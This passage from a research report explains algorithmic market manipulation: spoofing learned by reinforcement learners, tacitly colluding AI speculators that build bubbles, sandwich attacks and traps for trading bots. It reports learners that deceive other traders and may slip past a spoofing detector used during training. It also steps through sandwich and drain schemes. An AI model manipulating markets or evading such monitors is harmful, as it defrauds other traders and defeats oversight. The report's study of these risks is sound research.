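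Byrd's experiment is stronger evidence. He replaced the hand-written spoofer with a Q-learner that could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel that order, sell, or do nothing. None of these actions is spoofing by itself. The reward was the profit from each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. After training for 10 simulated days, the learner was placing buy orders to push up the price of shares it already owned, then selling the shares and cancelling the orders. With orders of 1,500 shares, it earned an average of $120,997 a day, more than the hand-written spoofer. A detector that Byrd had trained to recognize spoofing scored the learner's behaviour an average of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.842 for a program he wrote to spoof with the same actions.

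A version that could only buy or sell immediately, or do nothing, earned $405 a day and never spoofed. It could not leave an order in the book and cancel it later, so the result shows that restricting a learner's actions can prevent spoofing, but does not show that a learner able to place and cancel orders would avoid it.

Cartea and colleagues asked more generally when spoofing is the best strategy. They modelled a market maker, a trader that earns money by continually offering both to buy and to sell. At each step, it can place a small or large limit order on either side, place a market order, or do nothing. Its reward is

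change in wealth − α × (inventory)²

where the inventory is the number of units it holds or owes, and α measures how much it dislikes the risk of holding them. The model counts a large order on one side followed by an order on the other side as spoofing.

Suppose the market maker has Intel shares to sell and the book is neutral. If it places a sell order now, the order has a 13.8% chance of trading in the next five seconds. If it first places a large buy order to tilt the book, that chance rises to 23.5%. But spoofing takes longer, and there is a chance of about 13% that the buy order trades and leaves the market maker with even more shares. A market maker with a high α therefore sells directly, while one with a lower α may do better by spoofing.

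The paper proves that, for some values of α, the best strategy includes spoofing if orders respond to the imbalance in the usual way. This means that as the book becomes more buy-heavy, a sell order becomes more likely to trade and a buy order less likely. A sell order must also be more likely to trade than a buy order when the book is buy-heavy, and less likely when it is sell-heavy. All six Nasdaq stocks provided suitable conditions. Under such conditions, any algorithm that reliably finds the best strategy would learn to spoof.

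In the same model, spoofing is not profitable, and an algorithm would not learn it, if the market maker is too averse to holding inventory. The same is true if the gap between the best bid and the best ask is close to zero, since the market maker can then trade immediately at almost no cost, or if the false orders have no meaningful effect on the imbalance. The proof concerns the best strategy, which a real algorithm might never find if it stops learning too early.

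In some cases, the market maker wants its large order to trade. For Amazon shares, spoofing was optimal only in those cases, because the imbalance in the order book gave the market maker a good chance of immediately reselling at a profit. This complicates the legal definition of spoofing, which depends on an intention to cancel the order. Two learning market makers can also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

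Byrd tried to stop the Q-learner from spoofing by using the detector during training. One method reduced the reward from a profitable trade when the recent actions looked like spoofing. The other made suspicious actions less likely. The average detector score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 with the first method and 0.043 with the second, while profits fell from $61,764 a day to about $20,000 and $22,000. But most order-book readers still lost about $84,000 a day each, roughly 50 times as much as in the honest market. The learner may have found a way to mislead them that the detector didn't recognize. Byrd acknowledges that the method can't discourage such behaviour.

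### Ignoring the book, hiding it or trading in batches

Traders can protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but then they lose useful information. In one of Wang and colleagues' markets with 28 traders, total gains from trade were about 18,200 when traders could read the book and about 16,900 when none could, a difference of 7%. In a few markets with 65 traders and very noisy estimates, ignoring the book did no harm.

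Traders therefore have a reason to keep reading the order book even if they know about the spoofer. When Wang and colleagues added the spoofer and let traders choose their strategies again, the share who read the book usually fell but rarely reached zero. In one market, it fell from between 88% and 98% to 78%, which would still have left a spoofer many traders to deceive.

Traders can defend themselves at less cost by ignoring only the part of the order book where false orders are likely to be. Wang and colleagues' spoofer placed its orders just behind the best bid, so traders who ignored the second-best price almost eliminated the effect of spoofing on prices. In markets without spoofing, they did nearly as well as traders who used the whole book. A spoofer can respond by moving its orders to another price, but orders further from the best bid have less influence.

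Exchanges could also hide the best few prices on each side of the order book from everyone. A spoofer then has to place its orders further from the best bid to make them visible, and cannot easily tell how many real orders protect them from being filled. In markets where the asset's value fluctuated moderately, hiding one or two price levels protected traders from spoofing and reduced their gains only slightly. In one such market, hiding one level reduced ordinary traders' gains by less than 0.4% when there was no spoofer. Where the value fluctuated strongly, hiding four levels drove out all the traders that read the order book and reduced gains by about 5%. A spoofer could place small test orders to uncover hidden prices, but the effort and the risk of unwanted trades generally outweighed the benefit.

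Fees for cancelling orders would make spoofing more expensive too. Wang and colleagues note the objection that the fees would discourage traders who provide useful offers and have to update them often, and could slow a market's recovery after a crash.

Batch auctions, also known as frequent call markets, remove the spoofer's speed advantage because the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together. Liu and colleagues compared batches of 10 time steps with continuous trading. The table shows their results for 200 traders and an asset with a relatively unstable value. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

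| | Continuous trading | Batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders' average gain, without spoofing | 6,420 | 6,417 |
| Other traders' average gain, with spoofing | 6,049 | 6,739 |
| Spoofer's gain | 6,664 | −20,796 |
| Units of false orders that traded | 3.2 | 1,457 |
| Efficiency, without spoofing | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Efficiency, with spoofing | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In continuous trading, the spoofer moves its false orders as soon as the best bid changes. In a batch auction, it gets no new information until the batch ends, and by then many of its orders have traded at bad prices. A slow spoofer also lost heavily in continuous trading, which supports the idea that the delay causes the losses. Making the length of each batch random slightly increased the spoofer's losses without reducing efficiency.

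When traders could choose whether to spoof, 18% to 29% did so under continuous trading and none did in batch auctions. But the spoofer followed the same rule in both markets, and a spoofer that placed smaller orders or timed them around the batches might do better. Even a losing spoofer made the batch auctions less efficient, so these auctions protect the market mainly by removing the incentive to spoof. They also make every trader wait for the end of a batch, which can hurt a trader who needs to offset a risk immediately. Liu and colleagues did not measure that harm.

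## Manufactured price trends and traders that follow them

A spoofer has to cancel its orders before anyone trades against them, but a trader can also mislead others with orders it intends to fill. A large purchase raises the price, some traders buy because it is rising, and the first buyer then sells to them at a higher price. In fast electronic markets, traders and regulators call this momentum ignition.

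A manufactured price trend exploits feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Their rule is often sensible. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) cites several studies which found that share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction in the short term and reverse in the long run, so buying recent winners can be profitable. A feedback trader is naive because it treats a price rise as evidence about the asset and ignores the possibility that someone raised the price expecting the trader to buy.

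### Buying first and selling to the followers

Suppose a share trades at $10.00. Each share bought raises the price by 1 cent, and each share sold lowers it by 1 cent.

| Step | Price before | Price after | Average price of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter buys 100 shares | $10.00 | $11.00 | $10.50 |
| Followers buy 100 shares | $11.00 | $12.00 | $11.50 |
| Exploiter sells 100 shares | $12.00 | $11.00 | $11.50 |
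| Followers sell 100 shares | $11.00 | $10.00 | $10.50 |

The exploiter gains $100, the followers lose $100, and the price ends where it began. Without the followers, the exploiter would have pushed the price down from $11.00 to $10.00 as it sold, and would have broken even before costs. Its profit in this example is

price change per share × exploiter's shares × followers' shares

The scheme is profitable if the followers' purchases raise the price by more than the exploiter's cost of buying and selling a share. Here they raise the price by $1, so the exploiter profits if buying and selling each cost less than 50 cents a share.

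The exploiter doesn't need to know the followers' exact formula, but it needs a good idea of how much they will buy and how long they will hold. If the followers sold first, the price would be back at $11.00 before the exploiter started selling, and it would make no profit. The exploiter also owns shares in the meantime, so it loses money if bad news arrives or nobody follows.

### The 1990 model

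Economists long doubted that speculation of this kind could last. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) quote Milton Friedman's argument that calling speculation destabilizing is largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money. Speculators who make money buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, which should smooth out price movements. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that this reasoning can fail if other traders follow trends. Speculators may then profit by buying before the trend followers do, and these early purchases can trigger the trend followers' demand.

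The model has three kinds of trader. Rational speculators learn early about news that affects the asset's value. Passive investors learn the same news one date later, and buy when the price is below their estimate of the value and sell when it is above. Feedback traders buy in proportion to the previous price rise. Arnold and Brunner restate the version in which the speculators' information is exact.

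Let v be the asset's expected value before the news and Φ the change that the news brings. For every dollar by which the price exceeds the expected value, speculators and passive investors together sell α units. For every dollar by which the price rose at date 1, feedback traders buy β units at date 2. Supply then meets demand at date 2 when

β(p₁ − p₀) = α(p₂ − v − Φ)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the prices at the three trading dates. If speculators expected the price to rise between dates 1 and 2, they would buy more at date 1 until the two prices were equal. Since p₀ is v, this gives

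p₁ = p₂ = v + Φ × α / (α − β)

Suppose the asset is worth $100, the news adds $10, α is 1 and β is 0.5.

| Date | What happens | Price without speculators | Price with speculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No news yet | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | Speculators, if there are any, learn the news | $100 | $120 |
| 2 | Passive investors learn it; feedback traders respond to date 1 | $110 | $120 |
| 3 | The asset pays out | $110 on average | $110 on average |

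With speculators in the market, the feedback traders buy 10 units at $120 and lose an average of $10 on each. Without speculators, the price does not rise at date 1, so the feedback traders don't buy and avoid the loss.

The speculators earn nothing by buying at date 1 and selling at date 2, because competition has already raised the price to $120. They profit by selling short, or selling borrowed units, at a price above what the units will probably be worth. Passive investors do the same at date 2 and earn just as much per unit. The speculators risk a loss, since the final payout could exceed $120. Arnold and Brunner therefore note that the extra $10 can count as payment for bearing risk rather than as a sign of a bubble.

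The overshoot depends heavily on how strongly the followers respond. If β were 0.9, the same news would push the price to $200. The formula works only if β is less than α, because otherwise the followers would want to buy more than the other traders would sell at any price.

Whether speculators destabilize the price also depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the payout and assume that feedback traders respond only to the latest price change. With speculators, the price goes to $110 at date 1 and stays there. The feedback traders still buy at date 2, but they sell at date 3 because the price has stopped rising. Speculators can sell to them and buy back at the same price without risk, and competition between speculators removes any premium. Without speculators, the price would reach $110 at date 2, when the passive investors learn the news, and the feedback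 traders would then push it to $115, so speculation makes the price more stable in this version. In the general model with one piece of news, speculators cause an overshoot only if, on the last trading date, feedback traders are still responding to the jump that the news caused.

### Learning programs that build a bubble together

Nobody plans the overshoot in the 1990 model, since every speculator takes the price as given. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, presents research with Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on speculators that are few and large enough to move the price. The simulated market has three groups:

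- feedback traders, who follow price movements
- arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but face constraints on how much they can do
- a small number of informed speculators, which are programs trained by reinforcement learning

Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, distinguishes "reactive" Q-learning, which responds only to the results of past actions, from "coupled" Q-learning, in which the program also anticipates future events and plans for them. The difference matters because the first step of a manufactured trend looks like a mistake. In the earlier example, the exploiter paid an average of $10.50 for shares worth $10.00. That purchase makes sense only as a way to change the followers' behaviour, just as playing Top for 5,000 rounds made sense only as a way to change a mean-based learner's later actions.

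Goldstein describes how the planning programs learned to buy together when the asset's value rises, pushing the price above the new value. They then sell together, and the price falls back to the value. They profit from this exaggerated rise and fall at the expense of the feedback traders. The programs can also create a negative bubble by selling until the price is too low, which leads the feedback traders to sell as well, and then buying back.

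The speculators thus coordinate tacitly with one another while exploiting feedback traders, who do not coordinate. The speculating programs exchange no messages and have no shared intention. Each has learned a strategy that works alongside the others.

#### Two obstacles to coordination

Such coordination is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Dou identifies two obstacles, time inconsistency and weak punishment.

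Time inconsistency means that a plan worth agreeing to at the start is no longer worth keeping once a large bubble has formed. Suppose two speculators in the $10 example each buy 100 shares at the same pace, raising the price to $12, and followers then buy 200 shares, raising it to $14. If the speculators sell together at the same pace, each receives an average of $13 a share and gains $200. If one sells all its shares before the other starts, it receives an average of $13.50 and gains $250, while the other gains only $150. Doubling everyone's purchases would quadruple the extra gain from selling first instead of together, from $50 to $200. A speculator that expects its partner to sell early will want to sell even earlier, and if both see this in advance, they may never build the bubble.

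Dou finds that the usual remedy, punishing whoever breaks the plan, is weak when no large bubble appears. In the example, a speculator could punish a partner by selling heavily while the partner still holds shares. But if the partner never made its planned purchases, the price would still be close to $10.00 and the partner would have little to lose.

The programs overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Under a simple price-trigger rule, each program sticks to the cooperative strategy unless the price crosses a threshold, and then trades aggressively. The price serves as an indirect sign of whether another program has departed from that strategy. Goldstein writes that sustaining a bubble takes something more complex, because the programs have to coordinate an entire price path.

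#### When feedback trading is strong

The planning programs settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the exploiter's profit is proportional to the number of shares the followers buy. With few followers, a speculator that pushes up the price mostly has to push it back down at its own expense when it sells.

Similar programs may do some good in other conditions. The same three economists contributed a paper to *AI, Labor and Finance*, a January 2026 session hosted by the Association of Financial Economists. In their model, depending on the market environment, learning arbitrageurs can coordinate either to correct a mispricing, which stabilizes the market, or to ride a bubble and exit together, which destabilizes it.

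### Collusion by trading less

An earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), studies programs that act as speculators and have private information about an asset's value. Each program has an incentive to trade heavily on its information, but heavy trading reveals that information through the price and reduces the profit for all of them. They earn more by all trading cautiously.

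Reactive Q-learning was enough to produce this outcome. Goldstein reports that profits were well above the competitive level when the market had little random trading and when it had a lot, but not in between. With little random trading, the programs used price triggers to punish any program that traded too aggressively, a mechanism Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence". With a lot of random trading, the programs avoided aggressive trading because of a flaw in how they learned, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". After a few unlucky losses from trading aggressively, they stopped trying it.

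In the second case, the naive learners' mistakes happen to make all of them richer. They don't have to steer anyone to earn these profits, so this is collusion rather than exploitation of a particular learning rule. Collusion makes prices less informative because the speculators trade too little on what they know, whereas a manufactured bubble moves prices further than the news justifies.

### Can a single program discover manipulation?

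A program can manipulate prices without partners. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an experiment by Mizuta (2020) in an artificial market with trend-following traders. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which generates many strategies, keeps the more profitable ones and varies them over repeated rounds. The search produced a pump-and-dump strategy, in which a trader drives up the price and then sells, and the trend followers' reactions made it profitable. The trader in the early spoofing study, by contrast, could choose manipulation from a short list of options.

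Tsaknaki and colleagues' own experiment contains no trend followers. The profit comes instead from the way trades move the price. In their market, buying v units in one step raises the price permanently by

θ × v^δ

where θ sets the size of the effect and δ is less than 1, so large trades move the price less per unit than small ones. At their setting of δ = 0.1, buying ten units one at a time raises the price almost eight times as much as buying all ten at once. A trader can therefore buy slowly, which raises the price a lot, and sell quickly, which lowers it only a little.

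Each trade takes place at a temporarily worse price, and the total penalty grows with the square of the number of units traded at once, so selling everything together is too expensive. If the trader may use only one buying speed and one selling speed, the paper's formula implies that the best plan at its settings is to buy for the first 18 of the 21 steps and sell everything in the last three.

The trader has to start and end with no units, which means that it cannot profit simply by owning an asset that happens to rise. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways of finding a profitable plan from the same limited amount of trading data. One method knew the correct formula for the price and only had to estimate the size of the effects. The other was a reinforcement learner that knew no formula. The result depended on volatility, the size of the random price movements:

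| Volatility | Result |
|---|---|
| Low | Estimating the formula worked better |
| Intermediate | The reinforcement learner found profitable manipulation and did better |
| High | Neither method found it |

At intermediate volatility, small errors in the estimates spoiled the first method's plans. At high volatility, random movements hid the effect of the trader's orders. A noisy market thus gives some protection against a program that has to learn manipulation from limited data.

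Many empirical studies, which the paper also cites, find that real trades have this kind of diminishing effect on prices. However, those studies concern the immediate effect of individual trades, and the manipulation in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model relies on a lasting effect with the same shape. Their experiment also has no victims whose behaviour a learner could study, since a fixed formula stands in for the rest of the market. It is good evidence that a learner can discover a profitable price path without being told the formula, but only Mizuta's experiment tests whether a single program can find one that exploits trend followers.

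### A learner that follows trends and still makes money

A program may become a feedback trader just by learning from its profits. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, model a market in which a large Q-learner trades with rational investors. Its behaviour depends on one number, Q, which is its estimate of how much better it is to buy than to sell. In a simplified version with separate periods, the update is

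change in Q = learning rate × (2 × latest return − Q)

The return is doubled because selling would have lost whatever buying gained. Suppose Q is 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the asset returns 1. Q then rises to 0.2. With a suitable setting for how strongly demand responds to Q, the program goes from holding nothing to holding a tenth of a share. If the next return is zero, Q falls to 0.18 and the program sells a little. The program buys after gains and sells after losses, although nobody programmed it to follow trends.

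This creates a feedback loop. Good news about dividends raises the return, which raises Q, and the program's purchases raise the price further. Later returns then tend to be lower because the asset is more expensive, and Q falls back. Prices become more volatile, especially if the program is large or learns quickly. The rational investors anticipate the program's purchases and sales, while the program does not account for its own effect on prices. Banerjee and Szydlowski conclude that the investors make trading gains by exploiting the program's lack of sophistication.

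The program can still make a profit if the investors have other reasons to trade. Suppose many of them have incomes that rise and fall with the asset's dividends, so they sell the asset to insure themselves. Their selling lowers its price, so whoever holds it earns a higher return. The program learns from these returns to hold the asset, and earns money by providing the insurance that the sellers want. This makes investors better off on average, although those who also wanted to hold the asset face more competition.

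The program may be exploited even though it makes a profit, because a better response might have earned it more. But the result shows that a naive learner may have good reasons to stay in a market where others exploit it. Banerjee and Szydlowski therefore argue that blanket limits on algorithmic trading may be misguided.

Their result doesn't contradict Dou's, because the two models make different assumptions about the traders who face the learner. Banerjee and Szydlowski's rational investors can predict what the Q-learner will do, but there are so many of them that no single investor can affect the price, and so none can start a price rise to mislead it. Dou's speculators can start one because they are few and large.

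### Do losses drive naive traders out?

If feedback traders keep losing money, they should end up with too little to affect prices. This objection applies directly to the 1990 model, in which they lose $10 on every unit they buy after good news.

Naive traders don't always earn less than rational ones. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes a market in which naive traders' beliefs change unpredictably. Rational traders hesitate to bet heavily against them, because the mispricing might get worse before it gets better. The naive traders can then earn higher expected returns. But this protection comes from their unpredictability, so a program that reliably buys after every price rise doesn't have it and is the kind of trader an exploiter wants.

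A better explanation for why feedback traders survive is that most trends are not manufactured. A trader who earns money from ordinary trends can afford to lose some of it on manufactured ones, and may not be able to tell the two apart. New trend followers may also keep arriving if firms introduce learning programs that learn to follow trends, as Banerjee and Szydlowski's Q-learner does. Losses would then limit how often exploiters can manufacture trends, but would not stop them entirely.

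### Evidence from real markets

All the evidence that learning programs manufacture trends comes from simulated markets. Goldstein explains that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot look for the pattern directly in market records. He argues that the simulations are still quite credible because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't know it is in an experiment.

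That argument covers the speculators but not the market around them. The researchers decide how strongly the simulated feedback traders respond to prices, how much the arbitrageurs can do and how many speculators there are. Dou's main result depends on strong feedback trading, so its relevance to a real market depends on how strong feedback trading is there. Real trend followers may also change their rules after a few losses. Real speculators may face rivals whose algorithms respond differently to price triggers.

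Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported that there was not yet evidence of even the simpler case, collusion, in real financial markets. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in a passage that Banerjee and Szydlowski quote, that more autonomous trading models might in future find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies and so trigger or amplify price movements.

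Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more alike as investment firms adopted AI, especially at the firms that used it most (The Straits Times, *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*). Funds that hold the same shares and use similar models may also respond to a price rise in the same way, which would give an exploiter more followers at once. The study is evidence of crowding, but it doesn't show that the funds follow trends or that anyone is manipulating them.

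## Trading ahead of predictable orders

An exploiter has to raise the price before feedback traders will buy. Some other traders have to trade anyway, and everyone already knows it. If a fund must buy a share on Friday, others can buy it earlier in the week and sell it to the fund at a higher price, without sending any false signal.

### Index funds

An index fund holds the shares on a published list such as the S&P 500. When a company joins the list, every fund that follows the list has to buy the company's shares. Most buy at the closing price just before the change takes effect, because the index calculation uses that price.

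A fund that bought earlier might pay less, but its return would then differ from the index's, and investors judge index funds by the size of that difference. An inflated closing price lowers both returns equally, so the fund's investors bear a loss that doesn't show up in the difference.

Antti Petajisto's *The Index Premium and Its Hidden Cost for Index Funds* (2011) found that between 1990 and 2005, shares joining the S&P 500 rose by an average of 8.8% before the change took effect. It estimated that such price movements cost S&P 500 funds at least 0.21% to 0.28% of their assets a year, and funds tracking the smaller companies of the Russell 2000 at least 0.38% to 0.77%. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon's *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022) found that the abnormal return on joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the last decade studied, even though index funds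 had grown enormously.

One explanation is that people who trade first also supply liquidity. Suppose a fund has to buy 100 shares that trade at $10.00, and each share it buys at the close raises the price by 1 cent. Without anyone trading ahead of it, the fund would pay an average of $10.50. A trader who buys 100 shares gradually over the previous week gives other owners time to sell, so the price might rise only to $10.20. The trader pays about $10.10 on average and can sell to the fund at $10.30, which leaves both of them about 20 cents a share better off.

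The fund benefits only if the early traders compete with one another and don't buy too much. If they push the price to $11.00 before the close, the fund pays more than it would have without them. *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Hendrik Bessembinder and colleagues, 2016) found evidence that a fund can benefit. It studied a large oil fund that replaces its futures contracts on announced dates. On those dates, more traders offered to take the other side and trading was cheaper.

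### Forced sales

Distressed funds are in a worse position. A hedge fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them quickly if their price falls and its lender demands more collateral. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) showed in *Predatory Trading* that traders who know about such a sale may sell too and buy the asset back afterwards. The table uses the same price rule of 1 cent per share.

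| Step | Price before | Price after | Average price of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator sells 100 borrowed shares | $10.00 | $9.00 | $9.50 |
| Distressed fund sells 100 shares | $9.00 | $8.00 | $8.50 |
| Predator buys back 100 shares | $8.00 | $9.00 | $8.50 |

The predator gains $100, and the fund receives $850 instead of the $950 it would have received on its own. The price also overshoots, falling to $8.00 before it recovers to $9.00. If the fund found another lender and didn't sell, the predator would only break even before costs.

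Traders who could have bought from the distressed fund sell alongside it instead, so the market becomes illiquid when the fund most needs buyers. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show that a trader can profit from triggering another trader's crisis, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets. Unlike an index fund, a distressed fund has no time to wait for a calm market to develop around an announced date.

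### A sandwich trade, step by step

Public blockchains show who traded ahead of whom, which stock-market data rarely do. A blockchain is a shared ledger that a network of computers extends one block of transactions at a time. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a new trade normally waits in a public queue called the mempool until it enters a block. Anyone can read the queue. Whoever assembles the block decides the order of its trades, and bots pay for favourable positions.

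Many of these trades go through an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other. The simplest kind sets its price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool contains 55 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and 12,000 units of a token, so k is 660,000. A victim has submitted an order to buy tokens with 6 ETH. In a sandwich trade, an attacker buys just before the victim and sells just after. The table ignores fees.

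| Step | ETH in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 12,000 | |
| Attacker buys | 60 | 11,000 | 5 ETH for 1,000 tokens |
| Victim buys | 66 | 10,000 | 6 ETH for 1,000 tokens |
| Attacker sells | 60 | 11,000 | 1,000 tokens for 6 ETH |

The attacker gains 1 ETH. Without the attack, the victim could have bought the same 1,000 tokens for 5 ETH, or about 1,180 tokens for 6 ETH.

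Traders can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If the victim sets this minimum 5% below the expected 1,180 tokens, the attacker can spend only about 1.5 ETH beforehand without making the victim's trade fail, and its gain drops to about 0.33 ETH. But a strict limit also makes the trade more likely to fail when the price moves for other reasons. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) models how the best size for an attack depends on this limit, the size of the victim's trade and the depth of the pool.

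Real attacks have the same structure. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes one from 10 May 2025 in which a bot spent about 1.587 ETH on a token called RATO, a trader then spent 0.83 ETH on it, and the bot sold its tokens for about 1.642 ETH. The bot made nearly $130 before fees, and the trader received about 6% fewer tokens than it would have without the attack.

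### What sandwiches cost

Public dashboards can greatly exaggerate the losses. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a company that builds trading infrastructure for Ethereum, examined 30 days of data up to March 2026. The dashboard EigenPhi listed $4.749 million in profits for sandwich bots, but about 99% of that came from three attacks. For one of them, it reported a profit of nearly $1.8 million, although the victim had spent $1.44. Because the token charged a 90% fee on every trade, the dashboard credited the bot with tokens it had never received.

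Correcting the three errors lowers the average loss per sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22, and the average profit per attack from about $76 to under $1. These figures imply that traders lost about $1.4 million in roughly 62,000 attacks over 30 days. The bots paid about the same amount in fees because they compete for the same victims. Most of that money goes to the people who assemble and propose blocks, and some is destroyed under Ethereum's fee rules.

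That is about 2,100 attacks a day, less than half the average of over 4,400 that the same dashboard recorded between October 2022 and September 2024. Most traders stopped using the public queue during this time. By March 2026, about 85% of trades on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges, and 95% of their volume, went through private channels that send orders directly to the firms that assemble blocks.

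### How well private channels work

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) searched for sandwich attacks in three years of trades on six blockchains, up to June 2026. On Ethereum, it found 1.79 million attacks on trades from the public queue and only 30,607 on private ones, although the public share of trades fell from 60% to under 20% over the period. The private attacks earned the bots about $255,000 after fees. A single operator appears to have run all seven bots that specialized in attacks on private trades.

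*Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) gave a much higher earlier count of 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024 alone, with victims losing $409,237. Heimbach and colleagues find substantially fewer, and attribute part of the difference to gaps in the records of the public queue, which made some public trades look private. On either count, private channels have prevented most but not all sandwiches on Ethereum.

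Private trades can leak in several ways. Some channels auction bots the right to trade immediately after a customer and give the customer part of the payment, but bidders must first learn something about the order. One auction service hides parts of each order, and another mixes real orders with decoys, but a bot that sees both can match them and work out which orders are real. About 63% of the victims of attempted private sandwiches appear in the records of at least one such auction, though their orders may also have leaked elsewhere. Orders also become public when the network discards a block that has already been broadcast, and bots attacked 2,875 trades exposed in this way.

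Sandwiches are a much larger problem on Solana than on Ethereum, even though Solana has no built-in public queue. Heimbach and colleagues identified 28.0 million sandwiches on Solana, which earned 8,631 bots $345 million after fees. The count depends on how the researchers distinguish sandwich bots from frequent traders. They required sandwiches to make up at least a quarter of a bot's trades. Raising that threshold to half would reduce the total to 18.0 million, still far more than on Ethereum.

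At first, half of Solana's sandwich attacks occurred in blocks produced by validators (the computers that take turns adding blocks) with unusually many attacks. Solana's main organizations withdrew support from validators they blamed for the attacks, and the share of attacks in such blocks fell to 2%. But there were still about 20,000 attacks a day, and the victims were now concentrated among users of a few trading apps. The apps may be leaking orders, or their users may trade more of the obscure tokens that are easy to attack.

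A trader with predictable habits can also be sandwiched by an attacker who can't see the pending order, though seeing it makes the attack far more profitable. On Base, a network built on Ethereum, three wallets sold similar amounts of ether for a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot bought each token shortly before the expected trade and sold it shortly afterwards, apparently without seeing the order. It succeeded in 51% of its 239 attacks and earned $206 before fees. Another bot on Base, which probably did see pending orders because of a software fault, succeeded in 99% of 202 attacks and earned $1,885.

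### Bait for sandwich bots

A sandwich bot is predictable too, because it will trade whenever it sees a profitable victim. On 20 June 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from JaredFromSubway, a bot that had carried out an estimated 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* reconstructs how the trap worked:

1. The attacker created 66 fake tokens, some with names such as "Wrapped Ether", and set up pools in which trading them looked profitable.
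2. To trade, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to withdraw some of its real money. On Ethereum, a permission of this kind stays open until someone uses or cancels it.
3. The attacker let the bot win. In one early trade, it put in about 0.602 ether and got back 0.603.
4. The trades grew until the bot was approving withdrawals of about 92 ether at a time. It issued 423 approvals in 42 transactions.
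5. The attacker used all the open permissions at once.

The bot apparently evaluated each trade by its profit, without accounting for the permissions the trade left in place. The final withdrawal looks more like theft than trading, but the attacker didn't need to steal a password or key because the bot had authorized every transfer. Blockaid sells software meant to block such approvals, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as widespread. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that other analysts estimated a similar loss.

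### The Peraire-Bueno case

An earlier trap led to the first US criminal case about this kind of trading. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. According to CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024), they set up 16 validators and targeted three bots that lacked certain safety checks.

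The bots relied on a rule that their purchase, the victim's trade and their sale would go through in that order or not at all. To enforce this, an intermediary called a relay keeps a block's contents secret until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* describes how the brothers got around it. They placed eight bait orders, and the bots prepared to sandwich them. When one of the brothers' validators had its turn, it signed the commitment with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the contents. The brothers then built their own block, keeping the bots' purchases but replacing the bait orders with sales of the same tokens. The bots were left with tokens they could sell only for far less than they had paid. The validator paid a penalty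 of about 1 ether.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with offences including wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the prosecutors argued that both the switch from buying to selling and the invalid signature were deceptions. The defence replied that the bait orders contained no promise about the sequence of trades in the block. The trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree.

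On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers because prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. She reasoned that placing an order in the public queue was not a promise to carry it out, and that the false signature could not have influenced the relay, which never checked the fields. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* notes that she did not decide whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked.

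The bait orders resemble spoofing because the brothers never intended to carry them out. US law bans spoofing in futures markets, but Clarke noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. Bots that trade on such networks therefore have less legal protection than the programs that Sarao misled.

### Fixed rules and learning

Index funds follow published rules, and sandwich bots also seem to follow fixed rules. The bots calculate how a pending trade will move the price, then act if the calculation shows a profit. No published account indicates that the trapped bots adjusted their behaviour to past results. JaredFromSubway's small early wins therefore probably didn't change how it traded, but they confirmed to the attacker that the bait worked.

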